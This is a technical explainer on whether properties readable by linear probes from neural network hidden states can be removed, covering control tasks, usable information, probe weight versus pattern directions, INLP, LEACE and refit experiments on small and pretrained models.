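# Whether Information That Can Be Read from a Neural Network Can Also Be Removed

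## Reading a property from hidden states and intervening on it

Probing tests what information a neural network carries internally. A researcher records the numbers that the network computes between input and output, then trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property of the input from them, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, or whether a statement is true. Probes often succeed, even for properties that nobody trained the network to predict. Related research tries to remove such properties. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on one removal method, gives two motives. One is fairness, where a classifier should not have access to gender or race. The other is interpretability, where a researcher deletes a property to see how the network's behaviour changes. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that they consider dangerous from a model. An edit can remove whatever a probe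 can read only under certain conditions, and stating them requires being precise about what a probe measures.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which returns an updated vector for every token. The vector at a given layer and token position is the hidden state there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives its length as hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

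A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions. At position $t$, a head compares the state there with the states at positions 1 to $t$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and outputs a weighted average of vectors that it computes from those states. The other component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their outputs to the existing state instead of replacing it. Following *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026), one can write the state at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ as

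$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + \sum_j a_{\ell,j,t} + m_{\ell,t}.$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, with $a_{\ell,j,t}$ for what head $j$ adds, and the last term is the MLP's share.

This running sum is the residual stream. At any layer it equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added at that position. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the state into scores for the possible next tokens. Elhage and colleagues point out that information added by a layer stays in the stream until a later layer deletes it. Attention copies information between positions, so the same property can be in the states of several tokens at once. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the plural of "keys" probably also appears in the state at "cabinet", where the network needs it to predict "are". An edit at one position and one layer does not change the other copies.

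John Hewitt's undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why adding a vector at layer 10 does not simply add the same vector at layer 30, even though the residual stream is a sum. The added vector changes the input of every later layer. Those layers respond nonlinearly, so their own contributions to the sum also change, and no simple formula gives the amount. Finding out what an edit does downstream requires running the network and measuring the effect.

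### Probes, baselines and control tasks

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on annotated text, such as sentences with each word's part of speech labeled, and stores the hidden states of one layer. The network's weights stay fixed. A linear probe computes one score per label, $Ah + b$ for a state $h$, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ until the correct labels tend to get high probability. For a property with two values, the probe needs only a single weight vector $w$, called its reading direction, and predicts the value from the sign of $w \cdot h + b$. The researcher then tests the probe on text not used in training.

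A probe's accuracy means little by itself, because some labels are much more common than others. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, probed BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. Their linear probe labelled named entities with 93.53% accuracy, but always guessing the most common label would score 86.09%, so the probe avoided only a little over half of the errors that guessing would make. For coarse part-of-speech tags, the probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 92.34%, but this is much stronger evidence that the property can be read from the hidden states, because the most common tag covers only 31.76% of tokens.

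A probe with enough capacity can also beat this majority-class baseline by memorising a label for each word, because the word at each position can be identified from the hidden states. Its score is then weak evidence of how the network represents grammar. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train the same kind of probe on a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random label. Each word keeps its label wherever it occurs, and the labels have roughly the same overall frequencies as the real tags. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task the probe's selectivity.

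On ELMo, a recurrent network that produces a vector for each word in context, their linear probe reached 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units did barely better on the real tags (97.3%) but much better on the control task (92.8%), so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) still uses selectivity as its definition of linear decodability.

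Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) disagree in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They argue that there is no good reason to favour probes that memorise poorly, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. To measure how much information the states hold, they say, one should use whichever probe predicts best, however complex. Their argument is sound for one meaning of "information", but much of the confusion about removal comes from mixing up that meaning with another.

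### Two meanings of "contains information"

Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a property $T$ and a hidden state $R$ it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where the entropy $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about $T$ beforehand and $H(T \mid R)$ the uncertainty that remains once $R$ is known. For English part-of-speech tags, Pimentel and colleagues estimated an entropy of 3.61 bits, and their best probe on BERT's states left 0.23 bits. On that estimate the states hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag. They may hold more, because a better probe might leave less.

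The definition counts information about $T$ no matter how hard it is to decode from $R$. Mutual information also obeys the data processing inequality, $I(T; f(R)) \le I(T;R)$ for any function $f$, so computation can lose information about $T$ but never add any. A network computes its hidden states from the text, so no layer holds more information about a property of the text than the text itself does. If every sentence produces different states, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, and the states hold exactly as much information about the property as the text. The inequality applies to all the positions in a layer taken together. A single position can gain information from one layer to the next, because attention brings it in from other positions.

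By this standard, probing looks almost pointless. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the network. A trained network plausibly does make a property easier to extract. They urge others to define ease of extraction rigorously but don't do so themselves.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that an observer may use, for example all linear classifiers. The uncertainty about $Y$ given $X$ is then the lowest average loss that any member of the family achieves,

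$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right],$$

and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is the improvement over the best prediction without sight of $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text because unlimited computation could decrypt it. A reader with limited computation can't use the message until someone decrypts it.

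A toy hidden state with two entries shows the same gap for a linear probe. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if the subject of a sentence is plural and $-1$ if it is singular, and define $x_2$ the same way for the verb. All four combinations are equally common, and the property is whether the subject and verb agree.

| Sentence begins | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Agreement | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are | +1 | +1 | yes | +1 |
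| The key is | −1 | −1 | yes | +1 |
| The keys is | +1 | −1 | no | −1 |
| The key are | −1 | +1 | no | −1 |

The two entries settle the answer, so the state holds the full one bit. Yet the two "yes" states average to $(0,0)$, and so do the two "no" states. *LEACE* contains a proof that when the class averages coincide, no linear predictor achieves a lower loss than a constant one, for any convex loss. The reason is short. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class average, which here is the same for both classes, and under a convex loss any spread around that average can only hurt. A linear probe trained in the usual way ends up with zero weights and gives every sentence a 50% chance of agreement. (Accuracy is not a convex loss. A line placed by hand can get three of the four sentences right, which is why the exact statement is about loss.)

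Now suppose the next layer multiplies the two entries and writes the product into a third entry. The mutual information is still one bit, but a linear probe can now read the property perfectly, so the linear $\mathcal{V}$-information has risen from zero to one bit. A claim that a property is "gone" from a state is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which decoders cannot recover it.

### Five questions that need different evidence

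Four questions about a property are easily confused: whether it can be decoded from the hidden states, whether the network uses it, whether an edit can erase it or set it to another value, and whether a developer can delete it from the weights. Evidence for one answer is often no evidence for the next.

Decodability is the easiest property to establish. A probe from a stated family must beat the majority baseline on held-out text by a margin that a control task does not explain. Some researchers ask for more before they write that a state "encodes" something. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) also requires the same readout to give the opposite answer when a minimal change to the input reverses the correct one, while sham and random-direction controls stay at chance.

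A model uses a property if the property affects its behaviour, so testing for use means changing the property in the hidden state, leaving as much else as possible unchanged, and observing the output. Elazar and colleagues introduced a necessity test called amnesic probing, which removes a property and measures how much worse the model predicts words. Inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace an intervention. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) ranked a model's internal features by how well they align with a truth probe and by how much they drive the model's answers, and the two rankings overlapped by about 12%. *Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between readability and use as probe accuracy above chance minus the normalised effect of an intervention. A value near 1 means that a probe reads the property easily but the property makes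 no difference to the task.

A network may use a property that a probe fails to find, because the rest of the network may be a better decoder than the probe. Elazar and colleagues write that a probe at chance rules out use, which is too strong in general. *LEACE* adds the necessary condition that the family of decoders be expressive enough relative to the model. In the agreement example, a linear probe finds nothing, but a later layer can recover the property by multiplying two numbers.

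The basic evidence for erasure is a refit test, in which a researcher trains a new probe on the edited states. The old probe's failure proves little, since the edit may have disabled only that probe. The result of a refit test holds only for the family of probes tested. When no linear probe can do better than a constant guess, the condition is called linear guardedness, but the agreement example shows how much information can remain. An erasure claim also needs a measure of collateral damage, which a refit test does not provide. For example, replacing every hidden state with zeros erases any property perfectly but ruins the network.

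Steering sets a property to a new value, whereas erasure makes the states for different values indistinguishable to some decoder. Steering has to produce a state that the later layers process as they would a real input with the new value. The evidence for this is an output that changes as the new value implies and otherwise stays the same. A changed probe reading is not enough, since Tiwari and colleagues found features whose removal disturbed the probe's reading but flipped only about 6% of the model's answers. Even if a property is readable, adding the same vector to every state may not steer it. In the toy example, turning agreement into disagreement requires subtracting 2 from one entry of $(+1,+1)$ but adding 2 to one entry of $(-1,-1)$, and no single added vector does both.

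Deletion from the weights is the strongest of these claims and the hardest to support. Hidden states exist only while the network processes an input, but the weights persist between inputs and store facts that the current input may not use. Testing for deletion requires asking for the knowledge in many ways, because a model that fails to produce it for one phrasing may still produce it for another. It also requires a relearning test, in which the edited model is briefly retrained. If the model recovers facts that were not in the retraining data, its weights still held them in some form.

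### Editing a run and editing the weights

An intervention on hidden states replaces the state $h$ at a chosen layer and position with $r(h)$, and the later layers compute from the new state. *Represented but Ignored* (2026), which examines how audio-language models handle tone of voice, uses two versions. Direction injection moves the state along a direction computed from the average states of two classes. Activation patching replaces the whole state with one the model produced for a different recording. The patched state is therefore one the model does produce, but it also carries over any other differences between the recordings. Many erasure methods rely on a third version, projection, which removes the state's components along chosen directions.

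These interventions leave the weights unchanged, so removing the extra step restores the original network. This makes them well suited to experiments. Elazar and colleagues chose this method because retraining would have altered the model whose behaviour they wanted to explain. The method is less suitable as a safeguard, since anyone who has the weights can run the network without the extra step. A change to the weights, called unlearning when its purpose is to remove knowledge, applies to every later input and remains in every copy of the edited model. But it is also harder to target, because the same matrices process all text and a change meant for one fact can affect unrelated passages.

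Some edits to hidden states can be made as edits to weights instead. If a matrix $W$ reads a state $h$ after a linear edit $P$, the result $W(Ph)$ equals $(WP)h$, so a developer can replace $W$ with $WP$ and skip the separate edit. The new matrix's output doesn't depend on what $P$ removes. However, the state still carries the property, and any component with unchanged weights can still read it.

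## Why deleting a probe's direction leaves the property readable

The most common projection deletes the single direction that a probe reads. Let $w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length one. The edit replaces each state $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

The probe's score is $h \cdot w$, up to scale and a constant offset, so the edit subtracts exactly the part of the state that the probe responds to. Afterwards $h' \cdot w = 0$ for every input, so the probe always gives the same answer. The edit doesn't change the part of the state perpendicular to $w$.

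Researchers usually make this edit while the model runs and compare its accuracy on a task with and without the edit. They take a large drop as evidence that the model uses the property, and a drop near zero as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that both conclusions assume the edit removed the property from the layer. A refit test checks this assumption by training one more probe on the edited states.

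For a property with two values, a short calculation gives the exact condition under which the edit works against linear decoders. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average states of the two classes. The edit turns it into

$$\delta' = \delta - (\delta \cdot w)\,w,$$

which is zero only if $w$ points along $\delta$. When it is zero the class averages coincide, and by the proof in *LEACE* no linear predictor then achieves a lower loss than a constant one. When it is not zero, some linear predictor does. So the edit succeeds only if the probe's weights happen to line up with the difference of class means, and nothing in the training of a probe aims for that.

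### Redundant copies

Jiang gives a minimal example. Let a property $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let the state hold it twice, $h = (y, y)$. If a probe uses only the first entry, deleting its direction produces $(0, y)$. That probe can no longer read $y$, but a new one can read it from the second entry without error.

The effect on the model depends on which entry its later layers read. If they read the first, accuracy collapses even though the property is still in the state. If they read the second, nothing changes, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need $y$.

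In the example, the probe ignores one of two identical copies, but ordinary probe training penalises large weights, which favours equal weights on both entries. Deleting the direction $(1,1)$ would then remove both copies. Real copies, however, are unlikely to be identical. If one is noisier, the probe gives it less weight, even though the class means differ by the same amount in both entries. The weights then no longer point along $\delta$, so deleting their direction leaves part of the difference between the class means.

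An early practical case comes from word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. A well-known method for reducing gender bias computes a "gender direction" from pairs such as "he" and "she", then sets each neutral word's component along that direction to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and sorted their edited vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original bias in 92.5% of cases, compared with 99.9% before the edit. A flat boundary separates two clusters of this type, so a linear decoder can reach that accuracy on those words. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words also predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25% before the edit.

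Gonen and Goldberg attribute the remaining gender information to the distances between words. After the edit, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", because deleting one direction out of hundreds barely changes those distances.

### Reading directions and writing directions

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the difference of class means, even if the network's state holds only one copy of the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe this problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with a strong heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best decoder subtracts the second sensor from the first to cancel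 the heartbeat. It gives both sensors equally large weights even though the second contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

With numbers, let $s$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, let $n$ be independent noise from a standard normal distribution, and let the state be

$$x = (s + n,\; n).$$

The weights $(1,-1)$ give $(s+n) - n = s$, a perfect reading. Scaled to length one, the reading direction is $w = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the edit gives

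$$x' = (s+n,\; n) - \tfrac{s}{2}\,(1,-1) = \left(n + \tfrac{s}{2},\; n + \tfrac{s}{2}\right).$$

Half of $s$ has moved into the second entry, which contained none before. A refitted probe can do no better than check whether $n + s/2$ is positive. It is right with probability $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$, the chance that the noise doesn't outweigh the half unit of signal, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Deletion therefore lowers the best probe's accuracy from 100% to about 69%, whereas erasure would lower it to 50%.

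The class averages in this example are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so the property moves the state along $(1,0)$. This is its writing direction. Deleting $(1,0)$ leaves $(0, n)$, from which no decoder of any kind can recover $s$. (The edit also discards the copy of $n$ in the first entry, whereas the optimal linear eraser would leave $(n, n)$.)

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else, and one cannot tell from a single weight which of these it is for. They prove that a set of filters, written as the columns of a matrix $W$, has exactly one corresponding set of patterns,

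$$A = \Sigma_x\, W\, \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1},$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ that of the extracted signals. The result requires that whatever the extracted signals leave unexplained in the data be uncorrelated with them. For one probe with weights $w$, it reduces to $a = \Sigma_x w / \mathrm{Var}(w \cdot x)$. In the example,

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

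and the variance of the decoded signal is 1, so the formula recovers the writing direction from the reading direction. Filter and pattern point the same way if the entries of the state are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is unlikely in a trained network.

Each entry of the pattern is proportional to the covariance between one entry of the state and the probe's score. For a probe fitted by least squares, replacing the score with the true label gives the same direction. If the label has two values, the covariance with the label is proportional to the difference between the class means, so a researcher can estimate the writing direction by subtracting one class's average state from the other's, without training a probe. The estimate also includes anything else that differs between the classes, such as sentence length if the plural sentences in a dataset are longer.

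In language models, the direction of a probe's weights is far from that of its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes, covering 25 tasks and three layers in each of two models. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine between the pattern and the difference of class means was 0.99 in both models. The weights also varied more with the training data. Among five versions of a probe trained on different subsets, the least similar pair of weights had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the least similar pair of patterns.

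Deleting the direction of the probe's weights, which has cosine $c$ with $\delta$, leaves a fraction $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of $\delta$'s length. For $c = 0.30$ that is about 95%, so the class averages stay almost as far apart as before. The difference of means is the better direction to delete. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that, up to scale, it is also the vector that a common steering method adds.

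### Iterative nullspace projection

One can keep deleting directions until probes stop working, instead of looking for a better direction. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this procedure as iterative nullspace projection (INLP). The nullspace of a classifier with weight matrix $W$ is the set of vectors $x$ for which $Wx = 0$, so adding one of them to the input doesn't change the classifier's output. The algorithm runs as follows.

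1. Train a linear classifier $W_1$ to predict the property from the states.
2. Compute the matrix $P_1$ that projects any vector onto the nullspace of $W_1$. For a two-valued property this is $I - ww^\top$, the same edit as before.
3. Apply $P_1$ to all the states.
4. Train a new classifier $W_2$ on the edited states, project onto its nullspace as well, and continue until a new classifier can do no better than guess the most common label.
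5. Return the combined projection $P = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1$, which removes all the collected directions in one step.

Each new classifier is trained on states that have no component along the earlier directions, so its own direction is perpendicular to those directions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this and show that $P$ is therefore itself a projection, onto the vectors perpendicular to all the classifiers' directions. For a two-valued property, each round removes at most one dimension. Every round of the algorithm begins with a refit test.

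"Null It Out" tested INLP, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses, on GloVe embeddings of 7,500 words each with strong male bias, strong female bias and no gender bias. A linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy fell to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, which INLP is not designed to prevent. Ten rounds of INLP lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, while deleting ten hand-picked directions, defined by word pairs such as "woman" and "man", left it at 80.7%.

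Removing a property from a dataset as a whole may not remove it from every subgroup. Gender might be unreadable across all the biographies in a collection but still readable among those of nurses. A refit test therefore needs to cover any subgroup for which someone will claim erasure.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded from the number of INLP rounds that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in these embeddings. The example $x = (s+n, n)$ shows why this doesn't follow. INLP first deletes $(1,-1)$, which leaves $n + s/2$ in both entries. The next probe finds the direction $(1,1)$, and deleting that leaves $(0,0)$. INLP has deleted two directions to remove a property that was written along one, and it has also destroyed $n$.

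Something similar seems to have happened with the embeddings. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiments but used a single projection to delete the difference of class means. This reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the two genders to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. They attribute INLP's slowness to its classifier, a support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. The outermost points of each class determine that boundary, and the many interior points have little or no influence on it. The class means depend on every point, which also makes them sensitive to outliers.

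The single projection did less unintended damage to the embeddings than INLP. Of the 120 nearest neighbours checked, three for each of 40 random words, it changed 8 and INLP changed 43. After 35 rounds, INLP had raised the correlation between the embeddings' similarity scores and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489, but most of that improvement came from having fewer dimensions, not from removing gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues obtained 0.478 on average by deleting the difference of means and then 34 random directions. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy after the single projection, so the projection didn't make gender unreadable to every decoder either.

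### Refit tests in five architectures

Jiang ran the refit test systematically in small models trained on three tasks with known internal quantities. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the $S_3$ task, each token is one of two ways to rearrange three objects, and the model reports which of the six possible rearrangements results from combining the tokens so far. In the Dyck task, the model reads brackets of two types and reports how deeply they are nested, from 0 to 10.

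The models have four layers and hidden states with 128 entries. They include a transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2, which carry a running state forward instead of attending to earlier tokens) and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). The transformer and the state-space models have about 830,000 parameters each, and the recurrent networks have somewhat fewer. Four random seeds for each combination of task and architecture give 60 trained models.

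Deleting the probe's direction left the property readable in nearly all of the 60 models. Probes refitted after the deletion came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of them, and only one of the other two lost a substantial amount. In the transformer's first layer, a probe for nesting depth scored 1.000 before the deletion, and a refitted one scored 1.000 after it. For parity in Mamba's last layer, the scores were 0.987 before and 0.988 after. For a property with $K$ classes, a probe's weight vectors together distinguish the classes along $K-1$ directions. Deleting all of these directions at once didn't prevent refitted probes from recovering the property either.

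In the two-entry example, a refitted probe fell to 69% because after the deletion no other entry was left to cancel the noise. States with 128 entries have many other combinations of entries, which probably explains why the probes on those states recovered completely.

In Jiang's experiments, deleting one direction had very different effects on the models' own answers. On parity and $S_3$, the models lost between 0 and 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy, which would usually suggest that they don't use the property. On the Dyck task, the transformer lost close to a third, which would normally count as evidence of use. Yet the refitted probes did equally well in both cases. Deleting a single direction tests whether the model is sensitive to that direction, not whether it needs the property.

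Some of these damage figures are uncertain, because an appendix to the same preprint lists single-direction drops of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer on parity, well outside the range in the main text. The refit results don't depend on which figures are right.

### Deleting whole subspaces from a running model

To remove more than one direction, Jiang ran INLP on each model's states at the first layer where the property became readable, with a limit of 100 directions. He then deleted all the directions it found while the model ran. Deleting many directions can harm a model whatever they contain, so he also deleted random subspaces of the same size. The table gives averages over four seeds, with the drop again as a share of above-chance accuracy. The last four rows are for larger pretrained models, for which the limit was 256 directions out of 768.

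| Task | Model | Directions deleted | Refitted probe | Chance | Drop | Drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 96 | 0.656 | 0.500 | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.500 | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.500 | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| $S_3$ | Transformer | 96 | 0.194 | 0.167 | 96.8% | 3.9% |
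| $S_3$ | Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.167 | 98.1% | 2.1% |
| Dyck | Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 71.3% | 2.4% |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.500 | 88.6% | 1.3% |
| Dyck | Pythia-160M | 256 | 0.420 | 0.091 | 91.8% | 41.8% |
| Dyck | Mamba-130M | 256 | 0.492 | 0.091 | 71.3% | 10.3% |

On parity and $S_3$, the small models lost 78 to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, but they lost at most 3.9% with random subspaces. Jiang concludes that the models do depend on these representations and that the near-zero drops came from the inadequate edit.

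The evidence for this is strongest for Mamba-2, where the refitted probes ended close to chance. By contrast, the LSTM lost nearly all its accuracy on parity while a new probe could still read the property 86% of the time, so by the preprint's own argument the drop is little evidence of whether the model needs parity. The random subspaces also control only for the number of directions. INLP can delete other information that happens to help a probe, as it deleted $n$ in the example above, and a random subspace doesn't reproduce that loss.

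On the Dyck task, deleting 100 directions removes most of a 128-entry state, and deleting that many random directions is also destructive. The comparison is clearer with only 32 directions. The transformer lost 82.9%, compared with 3.8% for random directions, and Mamba lost 56.4%, compared with 3.2%. The LSTM lost 57.1%, but it also lost 28.1% with random directions, so its result supports a weaker conclusion.

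The pretrained models are Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which Jiang trained further on the tasks. On parity, deleting one direction lowered Pythia's performance by at most 3.6% and Mamba's by 0.02%, whereas deleting the INLP subspace lowered them by 71% and 89%. Mamba's drop from deleting one direction was so small because Jiang trained the probes on rescaled states in which every entry varies equally, and converting the weights back magnifies entries that hardly vary. The resulting direction carried no more of the state's variation than a random one, so deleting it changed almost nothing. Jiang also replaced the whole state at the answer position, one layer before the last, with the state from a different input. This restored 97.5% of the difference in the model's score for the other input's answer. The state there nearly determines the answer, although deleting a single direction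 had little effect.

Testing only the layer where a probe reads a property best can also mislead, because deleting the probe's direction may do more damage in another layer. In Mamba-130M, a probe read nesting depth best in the last layer, at 99.0%, but deleting its direction there lowered performance by only 0.67%. The same edit four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3%. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, the edit also did the most damage in an earlier layer than the one where the probe read best.

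The pretrained results are less certain than the averages suggest. INLP brought a refitted probe down to chance in only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs, so most of those erasures were incomplete. Results also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points for Pythia's 71% on parity. The work is a single-author preprint on artificial tasks, and it edits no model larger than 410 million parameters. Its main recommendation, to refit the probe before interpreting a deletion, doesn't depend on the size of these drops.

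One small Mamba model trained on parity is the only case in which a complete linear erasure did not reduce performance. After INLP deleted 23 directions, a new probe scored 51.4%, but the model solved the task as well as before. Jiang does not explain this result, which is puzzling because the edit came after the last of the model's four layers. In Mamba-130M, only a normalisation step and the output layer come after that point. If the small model ends in the same way, an almost linear decoder recovered parity where the refitted probes did not. Normalisation divides each state by a measure of its size, which is not linear and may have been enough to expose what the deletion left. The probe's training may also have missed a direction that the output layer could use. Training a nonlinear probe on the same edited states would help separate these explanations.

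## Removing a property from every linear decoder

A refit test shows only that one more probe failed, and its training may have missed a direction. *LEACE* replaces the search for probes with a condition on the states: no linear decoder beats a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average state. The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes these averages equal, called least-squares concept erasure (LEACE).

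### Equal class averages

Let $X$ be the hidden state and $Z$ the label, written as a vector with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. A linear decoder outputs one score per class, $b + AX$, and a loss $\mathcal{L}$ penalises scores that don't fit the label. A decoder that ignores the state outputs the same $b$ every time. The lowest expected loss it can reach is

$$L_0 = \inf_b \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(b, Z)\right].$$

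The state linearly guards the label if, for every loss that is nonnegative and convex in the scores, no choice of $A$ and $b$ brings the expected loss below $L_0$. Such losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss of ordinary probes. *LEACE* proves that the following statements are equivalent.

1. The state linearly guards the label.
2. Every class has the same average state, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j] = \mathbb{E}[X]$ for all $j$.
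3. Every entry of the state has zero covariance with every entry of the label, so the cross-covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is zero.

The step from equal averages to guardedness uses Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within class $j$ this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(b + AX, j) \mid Z = j\right] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}\left(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j],\, j\right) \;=\; \mathcal{L}\left(b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X],\, j\right).$$

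Replacing every state with its class average never raises the decoder's loss. If the class averages are all equal, the decoder then outputs the constant $b + A\,\mathbb{E}[X]$ for every state. Averaging over the classes shows that the original decoder's loss is at least the loss of this constant guess, which is at least $L_0$.

For the converse it is enough to find one convex loss for which unequal averages help, and cross-entropy will do. The best constant guess gives each class its overall frequency $p_j$. Starting from that guess, with $A = 0$, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights $a_j$ for class $j$ is

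$$p_j\left(\mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = j]\right).$$

If any class average differs from the overall average, this derivative is not zero, and a small step in the opposite direction gives a linear decoder with lower loss than the constant guess. The third statement follows because the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Z_j) = p_j\left(\mathbb{E}[X_i \mid Z = j] - \mathbb{E}[X_i]\right)$, is zero exactly when the averages agree.

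The equivalence also means that every linear score has the same average in every class, though the distributions of scores can still differ. For example, the scores might be $\pm 1$ in one class and $\pm 5$ in another, and a decoder that squares the score could tell them apart. *LEACE* mentions that the output probabilities of a classifier with several classes can similarly reveal the erased property to a second classifier, because turning scores into probabilities is nonlinear.

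### What an eraser has to delete

Suppose the edit multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a constant, $r(x) = Px + b$. Adding a constant doesn't affect covariance, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(PX + b,\, Z) = P\,\Sigma_{XZ},$$

and the edited state guards the label if and only if $P\,\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. Each column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is proportional to the difference between one class average and the overall average. The matrix must send all these differences to zero. With $K$ classes they span at most $K - 1$ directions. A property with two values has only one, the difference of class means $\delta$.

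The single projection that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used deletes $\delta$, so it always satisfies the condition, although they had no proof of this. When there are several classes, spectral attribute removal (SAL) projects out the directions of $\Sigma_{XZ}$, and it guards the label if it removes all of them.

An earlier approach looked for the right directions by optimisation. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a game between a decoder with weights $\theta$ and an orthogonal projection $P$ that deletes $k$ directions:

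$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P}\; \sum_n \mathcal{L}\left(y_n,\, \theta^\top P x_n\right).$$

The game is between a decoder trained to minimize the loss and a projection chosen to maximize it. For squared error and a single numerical label, the game has an exact solution. If the data are centred, with the states as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$, the best projection deletes the writing direction $X^\top y$, which is the direction of the covariance between states and label. The decoder then does no better than a constant guess, and its error equals the variance of the label. INLP, which deletes one trained classifier's direction after another, would start with the reading direction $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, the weights of the best regression.

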